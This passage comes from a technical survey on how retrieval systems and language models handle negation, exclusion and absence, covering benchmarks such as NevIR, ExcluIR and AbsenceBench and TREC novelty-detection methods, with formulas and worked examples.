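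$$|q \cdot d_1 - q \cdot d_2| \le \lVert d_1 - d_2 \rVert$$

When the vectors nearly coincide, even a perfect query vector separates the documents by very little, and a small error can reverse their order.

NevIR, a benchmark by Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2024), tests this situation. Each item has two documents that are identical except for a negation, and two queries, each of which fits one of the documents. A system gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores zero, so a score far below 25% shows that a system consistently ignores negation.

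*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests with nearly the same results and added newer systems. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name for queries that exclude something. For each pair of related documents, ChatGPT wrote a query that fits both, then revised it to rule out information from one. Seventeen workers checked and corrected a sample, which left 3,452 test queries. Another 70,293 queries that were not manually checked form a training set. The main score is how often the wanted document ranks above the excluded one, and random guessing gives 50%.

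The table shows the range of results for each type of system before any training on these benchmarks.

| Type of system | NevIR (chance 25%) | ExcluIR (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching, including learned word weights | 2–10% | 53–54% |
| Bi-encoder: one vector per text | 7–39% | 54–69% |
| Late interaction: one vector per token | 13–20% | 53–60% |
| Generative: writes out a document's identifier or text from it | not tested | 49–63% |
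| Cross-encoder: reads query and document together | 25–65% | 50–71% |
| Language model that puts a list of documents in order | 11–77% | no figures |

Systems that read the query and document together do best on NevIR, probably because they can relate a "not" in one to a "not" in the other. The highest score, 77.3%, came from o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. GPT-4o reached 70.1%, and the human score is 100%. Some of these two models' errors had little to do with negation, including one that required knowing that a "formal exhibition" counts as an officially organised event. Reading both together isn't sufficient, though, since a small Llama 3.1 model scored only 29.7% and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters only 11.4%.

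ColBERT, the late-interaction system, shows how the scoring method itself can get in the way. It has a vector for each token of the query and the document. For each query token it finds the best match in the document, and then it adds up the matches:

$$s(d,q) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Zhang and colleagues examined a query that excluded the band the Decemberists. The band's name matched the unwanted document strongly and raised its score a lot, while the word "excluding" added little when it should have made the name's contribution negative. The model can only avoid this by changing the vector of "Decemberists" when the name follows "excluding", and ColBERT apparently didn't learn to do that.

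### Two kinds of negation and what training transfers

NevIR and ExcluIR test mostly different kinds of negation. Petcu and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries of both benchmarks by type of negation. They classed 2,820 of the 3,452 ExcluIR queries, over 81%, as exclusionary. The true share is probably higher, because they also found exclusions worded differently among the queries with other labels, such as a request for facts about a gymnastics academy "while avoiding any mention of" one person's role. In NevIR's validation set of 225 pairs, the main types were sentences with "not" or "no" (79 pairs), prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" (54), and words with a negative meaning such as "refuse" (44).

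In a dataset they generated themselves, they also found that systems had significantly more trouble with exceptions such as "besides" than with other negations. This finding is less certain because human annotators also disagreed most about exceptions, and human accuracy on the whole dataset was only about 66%.

This difference matters for training. Fine-tuning on NevIR raised the NevIR scores of van den Elsen and colleagues' bi-encoder and late-interaction models to around 50%, and those of their cross-encoder and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to around 75%. But only the cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, also improved on ExcluIR. Training the other models on ExcluIR didn't improve their NevIR scores either. Training on both sets together gave the best or nearly the best results on each. Most of the models, then, had learned a particular kind of test, and a model that can tell "locked" from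 "unlocked" may still fail to leave out what a query excludes.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the ExcluIR training set improved generative retrievers most, by an average of 17.75 points, compared with 4.77 for dense retrievers. SEAL, the best generative retriever, rose from 60.0% to 78.0%. ColBERT stayed just below 60%, as one would expect if its scoring formula is the obstacle.

Fine-tuning can also damage ordinary search. When van den Elsen and colleagues kept the version of their bi-encoder that did best on NevIR's validation set, it was almost useless on MS MARCO, a standard benchmark, where it scored 0.06. The benchmark's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, counting only the top ten. When they instead chose the version with the best average over both benchmarks, the MS MARCO score was 0.20, and accuracy on NevIR fell only from 50.1% to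 48.9%. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this damage by mixing exclusion queries with ordinary ones during fine-tuning, and SEAL's score on the ordinary test fell by about one point.

### Scoring the excluded part separately

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, left the retriever unchanged and gave the job of reading the exclusion to a language model. GPT-4o mini splits the query into a target, which is the positive request, and a trap, which is the excluded part. For "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport", the trap is "Dayton International Airport". The system then subtracts each document's similarity to the trap from its similarity to the original query q:

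$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\, s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues tried this on ExcluIR's test queries and its collection of 90,406 documents. The table gives results for one of OpenAI's embedding models, text-embedding-3-small. The last row shows the results of searching for the target without the penalty.

| Search | Wanted document in the top five | Excluded document in the top five |
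|---|---|---|
| Original query | 93.8% | 87.9% |
| Original query, β = 0.3 | 93.7% | 54.3% |
| Original query, β = 0.5 | 92.5% | 23.9% |
| Original query, β = 1 | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| Target only | 92.7% | 30.1% |

In the last row, removing the excluded part from the query cut unwanted results from 87.9% to 30.1%, so most of them had appeared because the query mentioned the excluded thing. A small language model could find the exclusion in the query, but the dense retriever failed because it turned "without Dayton" into a vector that was still similar to the one for "Dayton".

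Searching for the target alone worked much less well on 323 "not" questions from another dataset, BoolQuestions, where it reduced unwanted results only from 99.4% to 89.5%. That collection has just 646 documents, so there are few others to rank above an unwanted one and push it out of the top five. Many of its wanted and unwanted documents may also be too close together to separate by removing words from the query.

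Scoring whole documents also causes errors on ExcluIR. The wanted document sometimes mentions the excluded thing in passing, as when a film's page lists an excluded actor, and the penalty lowers its rank. Likewise, if the whole bridge notice were the trap, a document with the new bus timetable would lose points for resembling what the notice says about buses.

### Failures with and without a misreading

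The strongest evidence of a misreading in the generation experiments comes from another of Zhan and colleagues' tests, in which models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Across seven models, 22.8% of answers left the keyword out when the instruction was worded positively, compared with 58.9% when it was worded with "avoid". Answers that used the keyword more than once fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. The "avoid" wording banned every number of uses except one, and many models apparently took it as a ban on the word itself. The equivalent mistake with the bridge notice would be to leave out everything about buses.

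The individual models' compliance rates fit this explanation. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to split search queries, so whether a model handles an exclusion correctly depends a good deal on how the exclusion is phrased.

Rana's results for forbidden words are harder to interpret. A model that ignored the instruction in a fixed share of prompts would also break the ban more often where the word was more likely, so the link with semantic pressure doesn't rule out misreading. The changes in probability are more helpful, because in many of the failures the instruction did make the word less likely, but not by enough.

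Other failures are hard to blame on how models read the prompt. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* found that when code constraints conflicted with models' habits, compliance dropped by the same amount however the prompt encoded the constraints. If the wording had caused a misreading, the drop should have varied with the wording. *Don't Say It!* reports that in the game of Taboo, gpt-oss-20b, when allowed to reason first, broke the rule only with related forms of the forbidden words. It had interpreted the words as forbidden but applied the ban too narrowly.

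In Purpura and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never used a keyword from a list they had to avoid. When told to avoid superlatives such as "best" unless a source supported them, they complied in only 71% and 75% of answers. GPT-4o mini graded the superlatives and agreed with human graders a little over 80% of the time, so grading errors may account for part of the gap. Both instructions used the verb "avoid", which the models had no trouble with, but the second also required them to recognise which of their own claims it excluded.

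## Finding what one text has and another lacks

A model that understands what to exclude still has to work out what is left. The simplest test is to give the model two texts and ask which lines are in the first but not the second. This requires no interpretation, and a short program can do it by comparing lines. Language models had surprising difficulty with it in 2025, and they still struggle with part of it.

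### Listing the missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built the 4,302 tests in *AbsenceBench* by copying documents and deleting about 10% of the lines from each copy. The model saw the original, then the copy, and had to list exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software that show each added or deleted line. The two texts together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

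The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of listed lines that were really missing, with recall R, the share of missing lines that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. But only about 10% of the copied lines would be missing ones, so its F1 would be about 18%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average F1 | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
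|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2% | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4% | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

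The best average score was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. Mixtral did worse on poems than it would have by copying everything. Yet with texts of the same length, it gets a perfect score on the standard "needle in a haystack" test, which asks a model to find an out-of-place sentence.

Reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised the average score by 2.7 percentage points for Claude and 7.6 for Gemini. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per test, nearly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the original again to find what was missing. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, scored only 30.4%.

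Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instruction came after the two texts instead of before them, and the two other models in this test also scored lower. Perhaps a model that gets the instruction first can start comparing the texts as it processes them. The order made little difference for pull requests.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines from 0% to 50%, and models scored worse on poems and numbers when fewer lines were missing. Their explanation is that frequent deletions often fall next to each other, so a model that has found one missing line can keep copying until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas isolated gaps force it to stop and start again.

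The scoring may explain part of this as well. If a model found 80% of the missing lines and wrongly listed 5% of the others at every deletion rate, its F1 would be 71% with a tenth of the lines missing and 86% with half missing, because false alarms make up a larger share of the lines it lists when fewer are missing. So the result doesn't establish that a given gap is harder to notice when there are few others.

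### Why a gap might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, which works by matching. The current position has a query vector q, each position it can draw on has a key vector k_j, and position j receives the weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in these vectors. The weights add up to 1 over the positions that exist. A deleted line has no position in the copy and therefore no key, so no query can pick it out there.

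To test the idea, they marked each gap in the copy with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |

The average gain was 35.7%. This is a relative figure, and the gain in percentage points was about 16.

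The result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. A marker gives attention something to match, but it also shows where the gap is and how many lines are missing. The model then only has to find the line before the marker in the original and copy what comes next, the kind of pattern completion induction heads perform. A person would also find the marked version easier. Markers can't be used on a real text with unknown gaps, either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out about clinical notes that anyone who could place the marker would already have found the omission.

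Even when no marker shows where a line was removed, the line after the gap follows a different line than it does in the original. A model could in principle detect this by attending to both texts, but how reliably models learn to do so is an open question.

The other evidence for the hypothesis comes from a test in which Fu and colleagues added lines to the copy, at the same rate, instead of deleting them. The same three models scored about 99.5% on poems and between 86% and 97% on pull requests. But the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the researchers told the models so in the prompt. A model could therefore spot an added line in a nineteenth-century poem without comparing the two texts.

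*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu et al., 2026) used less conspicuous additions, such as invented clauses in legal contracts and changes in pull requests. The paper mainly studies text with stray spaces inside words, but it includes results for both tasks on clean text. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 found added lines in pull requests almost perfectly, while missing lines were generally harder to find. An odd topic therefore can't be the whole reason additions are easier to find, although invented lines may still stand out a little.

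This difference is stranger than it looks, because in both tasks the model compares a longer text with a shorter one and lists the extra lines. Apart from the nature of those lines, only the order changes: the longer text comes first when lines are missing and second when lines are added. In these models, each position can draw only on earlier ones. When the model reaches an extra line in the second text, it can therefore compare that line with the first text and immediately detect that it is new. An extra line in the first text comes before the copy, so nothing computed at its position can depend on what the copy lacks.

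If this is right, the order of the texts matters as much as whether something is absent. Fu and colleagues didn't test this directly by showing the same pairs of texts in both orders. An order effect would help slightly with requests to add only what is new, because the supplied text usually comes before the answer, so the model can compare each statement in the answer with everything in the text. Thinking of something the text leaves out, such as the rule for cyclists in the bridge example, would still be like finding a gap.

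### Scores since 2025

By June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2%. Higher scores come from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a coding agent could rebuild published benchmarks from a description and used AbsenceBench as one of five examples. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 81.1% on one rebuilt version, with 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests. On another, it averaged 74.0%, with 23.4% on pull requests.

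A model from 2025 therefore came close to solving the poem and number tasks in both versions, so any difficulty attention has with gaps isn't a firm limit on what such models can do. The pull request scores are harder to interpret because they differ by 21 points between the two versions, and that difference must partly reflect how the agent built each version.

Tong and colleagues found another reason to doubt that the pull requests test only whether a model notices gaps. As they inserted a space after the first character of more words, all three of their models got better at finding the missing lines. Code is full of long names without spaces, and breaking these up apparently made the lines easier to match. The same change didn't steadily improve results on contracts and mathematics problems.

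They describe all three models as far from perfect at detecting missing lines. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody appears to have published AbsenceBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Models also struggle to notice what is missing from images. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from objects in photographs. Nine models released in 2026 noticed in only 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people.

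### Short lists

Set differences can be difficult for models even when the inputs are short. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE*, gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, two sets of 2 to 16 numbers or words each. The models had to find the union, intersection, difference or symmetric difference (the members in exactly one of the sets). Average accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%, depending on the model. Low scores became more common as the sets grew and as the operation changed from union to symmetric difference, which combines two set differences.

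Those models are long out of date, but one of the experiments is still instructive. Akhbari and colleagues filled each set with words from a different category, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other. The models did better on these sets than on random words. When the researchers swapped half the members, so that each set contained both mammals and vehicles, the models failed in a way they didn't with random words. They were apparently using the words' meanings to keep the sets apart, even though only the words themselves mattered.

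Matching by meaning can produce a wrong set difference. If A contains "ganja" and B contains "marijuana", A \ B should keep "ganja" because the words are different, but a model that treats them as the same would drop it. When a user asks a model not to repeat a supplied text, however, matching by meaning is what the user wants, because a point repeated in other words is still a repetition. A model can therefore fail a test of literal set difference because of a tendency that would help it follow an exclusion constraint.

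### Judging members and listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that these tests combine. The researchers gave models a list of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that fit. Both conditions used the same 240 lists, and a program determined the right answers. Some models also wrote the rule as a short piece of code, which the researchers ran on the list.

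| Model | Judging, F1 | Listing, F1 | Gap in points | Rule as code, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.9% | 25.9% | 34.0 | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.7% | 40.5% | 25.2 | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.1% | 47.5% | 28.6 | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 93.2% | 67.3% | 25.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 96.1% | 88.1% | 8.0 | not tested |
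| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 98.4% | 97.6% | 0.8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 99.9% | 96.4% | 3.5 | not tested |

Larger Qwen models were better at both tasks, but they remained worse at listing than at judging. Judging letters is awkward for models that read tokens, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with integers and rules such as "is even". The Qwen models then judged almost perfectly, with F1 between 94% and 100%, but their F1 for listing the right numbers was only 66% to 79%.

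When a model lists a set, it repeatedly chooses the next member until it decides to stop, and it never has to judge the words it skips. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues replaced the free list with a form that had a checkbox for every word. Listing improved from 39.6% to 52.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but results remained well below those for separate judgements. Making many judgements in one answer seems harder than making them one at a time, even when the model can't skip any.

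Qwen2.5 7B listed more words than the correct sets contained, both before and after instruction training, so the models' errors did not come simply from stopping too early. The version without instruction training averaged 8.5 words per list, while the correct sets averaged 4.9, and the extra words did not improve its F1. Its lists included many wrong words and left out some right ones.

The results for code look impressive because the rule was already in the prompt. The model only had to restate it, and a computer then checked every word. A program could solve AbsenceBench in the same way. For the bridge notice, the rule would be "is covered by the notice", which nobody can write as a few lines of code.

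Reasoning helps for a similar reason, since it lets the model apply the rule to each candidate in turn. The remaining gap was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.1 and small for Claude Opus 4.8. These runs used 120 lists and the models' lowest reasoning settings.

Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no compact rule to apply. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for short programs from only a description of what each program should do. Good tests accept every correct program and reject incorrect ones. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 27.4 F1 points higher when it judged individual programs itself than when its tests judged them. Reasoning reduced the gap to 9.6 points. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 30.9 points without reasoning and 44.1 with it, though the uncertainty is large enough that reasoning may have made no real difference.

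Errors in these tests had a different cause from those in the word lists. Models often chose sensible inputs but got the expected outputs wrong, or tested for behaviour that the description never mentioned. So the programming results show that reasoning doesn't solve every problem of this type, but we can learn little from them about listing itself.

### Omissions in an answer key

A missing entry in a list is harder to correct than a wrong one, though either makes the list about equally wrong. A reviewer can question any entry on the list, but can notice a missing one only by thinking of it, which the original writer failed to do.

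Chen and colleagues measured the difference with lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists, removed two right words from others and asked models to correct the lists. Qwen2.5 7B caught 71% of the added words but only 10% of the missing ones. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and 15%. The 72-billion-parameter model caught 86% and 38%, but it proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions per list when the list was already correct.

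This kind of guessing makes raw detection rates misleading. GPT-5.1 reviewed lists made with the letter rules while it could see all 15 candidate words, so it could have found any omission by checking them one by one. It flagged over-inclusions 94% of the time and omissions 64% of the time, but it also proposed removals from 64% of correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for over-inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

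Some evidence suggests that this happens outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues ran a school-assessment service with 43,227 scored items, some of which needed complete lists of acceptable answers. An automatic grader attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the lists and 33 to answers that didn't belong on them. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader gave the same verdict again on failed items of this kind only 25% of the time.

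Such errors can make training less effective when developers use one model's list to train another. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 14B wrote answer keys for 2,400 questions that asked for a word with a given meaning. The keys contained only about half of the answers in WordNet. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5 3B. One copy earned a reward for answers in the model-written keys and the other for answers in WordNet. On new questions, 56.7% of the model's answers were in WordNet before training. Training raised this to 72.6% for the first copy and 91.1% for the second.

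The difference of 18.5 points probably overstates the harm, because WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms and the second copy was trained on the same standard later used to judge it. The model-written keys had wrong entries as well as missing ones. After training, about 18% of the answers they rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard, and Chen and colleagues think the wrong entries did more of the damage.

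The effect also appeared in larger models. With the same keys, Qwen2.5 72B scored 74.0% before training and 70.1% after it, while training on WordNet raised its score to 96.6%.

A second experiment used questions with exact answers, such as asking for a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written keys were much better in this experiment, containing 93% of the right answers and few wrong ones. Training on them gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for perfect keys. The loss of 1.9 points is small, but it appeared in all six pairs of training runs. It is also the cleaner estimate, because the reference answers are complete.

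### When nobody supplies the candidates

AbsenceBench gives the model both texts in full, and the tests with short lists give it every candidate. But when a user asks for facts about the bridge closure that aren't in the notice, the prompt contains only S, and the model has to come up with A itself, by thinking of candidates or, if it can search, looking for them.

The closest parallel in these experiments is the original version of the synonym task, in which the model had to list every word with a given meaning without being shown candidates. Qwen2.5 3B found 23% of the words in WordNet's lists, and even Qwen2.5 72B found only 58%. Larger models evidently knew more of the words or were better at recalling them.

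Chen and colleagues tried to improve the results by asking each question ten times, combining the answers and having the model check each candidate. The combined lists still contained at most 55% of the words in WordNet. Checking them didn't consistently improve on a single attempt. F1 was between 13% and 21% after checking, compared with 17% to 23% for a single attempt. The models had judged synonyms fairly well when the researchers chose the candidates, but they were much worse at judging their own suggestions, many of which were borderline.

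This test used Qwen2.5 models without reasoning, and synonyms are an unusually fuzzy category. A current model with reasoning might do better, especially with sources to draw on. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model can fix an incomplete list by generating more candidates and filtering them itself.

The comparison also differs, because Fu and colleagues count a line as found only if the model reproduces it exactly, apart from details such as capitalisation. A program that looks for identical lines would mark "The closure begins in early May" as new, although the bridge notice covers it. High scores on poems and numbers therefore show that a model can keep track of two texts, but not that it can recognise when a statement is already covered in different words.

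## Deciding whether a statement is already covered

Recognising the same fact in different words is an old problem in information retrieval, the study of search systems. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a Novelty track from 2002 to 2004. Participants' systems received a topic and an ordered set of documents, split into sentences, and had to return the relevant sentences that added something to the earlier ones.

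In the task Soboroff and Harman (2005) describe in *Novelty Detection*, information counted as new if it had not appeared earlier in the same set of documents, regardless of what the reader knew from elsewhere. They explain that the task used sentences rather than whole articles because nearly every news article contains something new, so a test on articles would have found few repeats.

In the first year of the TREC Novelty Track, NIST reused old topics, and its assessors marked a median of only 2% of sentences as relevant. A median of 93% of those were new, which left almost no repetition to detect, and Soboroff and Harman advise against using the data. In 2003 the assessors wrote 50 new topics, chose 25 relevant articles for each and put them in date order. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Novelty Track* (Soboroff, 2005) reports that the last year had 50 more topics and included some irrelevant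 documents to make the task harder. One of the track's four tasks tested novelty detection by itself by giving systems all the relevant sentences and having them pick out the new ones.

Two assessors judged each topic, and they often disagreed about which sentences were new. The second assessor also chose a median of 56% of the first assessor's new sentences in 2003 and 35% in 2004. These figures understate agreement about novelty, because each assessor looked for new sentences only among those they had marked as relevant. The figures for relevant sentences were 69% and 60%. But differences over relevance don't explain all the disagreement about novelty. Soboroff and Harman's *Overview of the TREC 2003 Novelty Track* lists one topic for which the two assessors marked 400 and 414 sentences as relevant. One considered 340 of them new and the other only 140.

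### Counting shared words

Most participants treated a sentence as new if it was different enough from the earlier ones, but their methods varied a lot. The University of Iowa counted names and noun phrases that had not appeared before, while Columbia University looked for unseen words.

*The Nature of Novelty Detection* (Zhao, Zhang and Ma, 2018) compares two basic measures. Let A be an earlier sentence and B the current one, and let A_i and B_i be the weights of word i in each. The weight is zero if the word is absent, and higher if it is frequent in the sentence and rare in the collection.

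$$\text{Sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \min(A_i,B_i)}{\sum_i \max(A_i,B_i)} \qquad \text{Overlap}(B \mid A) = \frac{\sum_i \min(A_i,B_i)}{\sum_i B_i}$$

Overlap fits the idea of coverage better than similarity does, because it depends on which sentence comes first. It measures how much of the current sentence the earlier one contains, while similarity is the same in either order. Suppose one sentence is "The bridge closes on 3 May and repairs take six weeks" and the other is "Repairs take six weeks". If every content word has weight 1, the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. The overlap is 1 if the long sentence comes first, since it contains the whole of the short one, and 0.5 if the short one comes first.

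The system compares the current sentence with each earlier one and counts it as redundant if the highest score is above a threshold. Zhao and colleagues used thresholds of 0.4 for similarity and 0.7 for overlap on the TREC sentences. The table applies both measures to the five candidate facts about the bridge closure. Each content word has weight 1, and words such as "the", "will" and "every" don't count.

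| Candidate | Highest similarity | Highest overlap | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure begins in early May | 0.14 | 0.25 | Covered |
| The bridge reopens in mid-June | 0.17 | 0.33 | Covered |
| Buses will use Mill Road and run every 20 minutes | 0.38 | 0.43 | Half covered |
| Repairs will cost 2 million pounds | 0.13 | 0.20 | New |
| Cyclists may still cross | 0 | 0 | New |

All five are classified as new. The paraphrase shares only the word "May" with the notice, and the reopening date shares only "bridge", so no reasonable threshold would mark these two as already covered and still mark the repair costs as new.

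It is just as easy to mistake a new statement for a repeat. "The bridge closes on 3 June" shares three of its four content words with the notice, an overlap of 0.75. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would discard it as a repeat, even though the reader may need the corrected date.

Whether the half-new bus sentence counts as covered depends on the unit being judged. Under the TREC rule, a sentence is redundant only if everything in it has appeared before, so this one is correctly judged new and the reader sees the route again. If the unit is the atomic fact, "Buses will use Mill Road" has an overlap of 0.75 and is removed, while "Buses will run every 20 minutes" has an overlap of 0.25 and is kept. Word overlap gives the right answer here once someone has separated the facts, but the formula can't separate them.

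### Distance and trade-offs

Another approach compares word frequencies. A "language model" in this older sense is just a table of how probable each word is in a text. A system builds one table for the current document d and one for the earlier text S, then measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(d \,\|\, S) = \sum_w p(w \mid d)\,\log \frac{p(w \mid d)}{p(w \mid S)}$$

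Words that are common in d and rare in S add most to the distance. A word in d that never occurs in S would make the distance infinite, so systems give unseen words a small probability. This adjustment matters a lot with a text as short as the bridge notice, because almost every candidate contains unseen words. The notice lacks "closure", "begins" and "early", just as it lacks "cyclists".

In *Novelty and redundancy detection in adaptive filtering*, Zhang, Callan and Minka (2002) worked on systems that pick out relevant documents from an incoming stream. They argued that relevance and redundancy need separate models because redundant documents are usually relevant. They found two of their five redundancy measures effective: cosine similarity, which is symmetric, and a measure based on a mixture of language models.

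Carbonell and Goldstein's maximal marginal relevance, from 1998, combines relevance and redundancy in one score. As Pehcevski, Thom and Vercoustre, in *Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX*, describe it, the aim is to balance a document's relevance to the query against its redundancy with what the user has already seen. If D is the set of candidates, C the items already chosen and q the query, the next item is

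$$\arg\max_{d \in D \setminus C} \left[\lambda\,\text{Sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{c \in C}\text{Sim}(d,c)\right]$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with similarity to what has already been chosen. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to something already chosen, while another has a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.5, they score 0.05 and 0.20, so the second is chosen. Raising λ to 0.8 changes the scores to 0.56 and 0.38, so the first is chosen even though it nearly repeats something already there.

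This is useful for arranging search results, but the formula can still select a repeat if it is relevant enough, and it always selects something, even when nothing new is left. A system also needs a threshold to decide whether a candidate is new enough to include.

### Several sentences together

Comparing a candidate statement with one earlier sentence at a time misses cases where several sentences together cover it. Zhao and colleagues analyse this using the relations of complete overlap, where one sentence contains all the meaning of another, and partial overlap, where two sentences share some meaning.

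If sentence A contains all of B and B contains all of C, then A contains all of C, but the same reasoning doesn't work for partial overlap. A sentence about the closing date and the bus route partly overlaps one about the closing date and another about the bus route, yet those two have nothing in common. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against grouping sentences into clusters and looking for repeats only within each cluster. A method of this kind was ineffective in the 2003 track.

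The middle sentence in that chain is also an example of joint coverage, because the other two together contain all of it but neither does alone. For each redundant document in the collection from Zhang, Callan and Minka's study, assessors listed the earlier documents that made it redundant. Zhao and colleagues report that about 35% of the redundant documents involved more than one earlier document. Some lists may include documents that would each have been enough alone, so the share that needed several could be lower.

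Pooling all the earlier sentences and measuring how much of the current one they account for can make new information look already covered, because in a long set of articles nearly every word has occurred somewhere. If "repairs", "cost", "million" and "pounds" came from four unrelated stories, the price of the bridge repairs would seem covered.

Zhao and colleagues' selected pool includes an earlier sentence only if its own overlap with the current sentence exceeds a selection threshold β. The current sentence is redundant if its overlap with the whole pool exceeds a second threshold, α. Setting β to zero admits every earlier sentence, which makes the method identical to the simple pool, while setting β equal to α gives the same results as comparing sentences one at a time. On the 2004 data, the best settings were β = 0.25 and α = 0.7.

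The table gives F scores for finding the new items. As in AbsenceBench, these scores combine precision and recall. The third collection, from Zhang, Callan and Minka, uses whole news articles as its units.

| Collection | Redundant items | Similarity | Overlap | Simple pool | Selected pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2003 | 34.1% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 81.5% |
| TREC 2004 | 53.7% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
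| News articles | 10.8% | 94.6% | 94.5% | Worse than overlap | 94.6% |

The simple pool did badly in 2003 because it discarded nearly a quarter of the new sentences. The selected pool avoided this problem but scored only slightly higher than overlap. On the 2004 data, it beat overlap on 40 of the 50 topics. When Zhao and colleagues learned the thresholds for each topic from the other 49, its lead fell from 1.2 points to 0.6 but remained statistically significant. They suspect that the 2004 assessors noticed more cases of joint coverage, but have no direct evidence.

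Similarity did as well as overlap, even though overlap fits the task better in theory. Near-duplicates could explain this, since the two measures agree when sentences have almost the same content and length.

None of this solves the reopening date, which has to be inferred, whereas the chain above only required adding facts together. "Repairs take six weeks" shares no content word with "The bridge reopens in mid-June", so the selected pool would leave out one of the two sentences needed to infer the date. Zhao and colleagues note that their framework could include derived facts, but their experiments covered only directly stated facts.

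### Why the F scores look high

An F score of 94.6% sounds like near-perfect novelty detection. But suppose a system does nothing and returns every item as new. Its recall is 1, and its precision is v, the share of items that really are new. Its score is therefore

$$F = \frac{2v}{1+v}$$

About 89% of the news articles were new, so a system that returns everything scores roughly 94%. Soboroff and Harman report that returning everything scored 77.4% on the 2003 sentences. The methods in the table improved on that by at most about 4 points.

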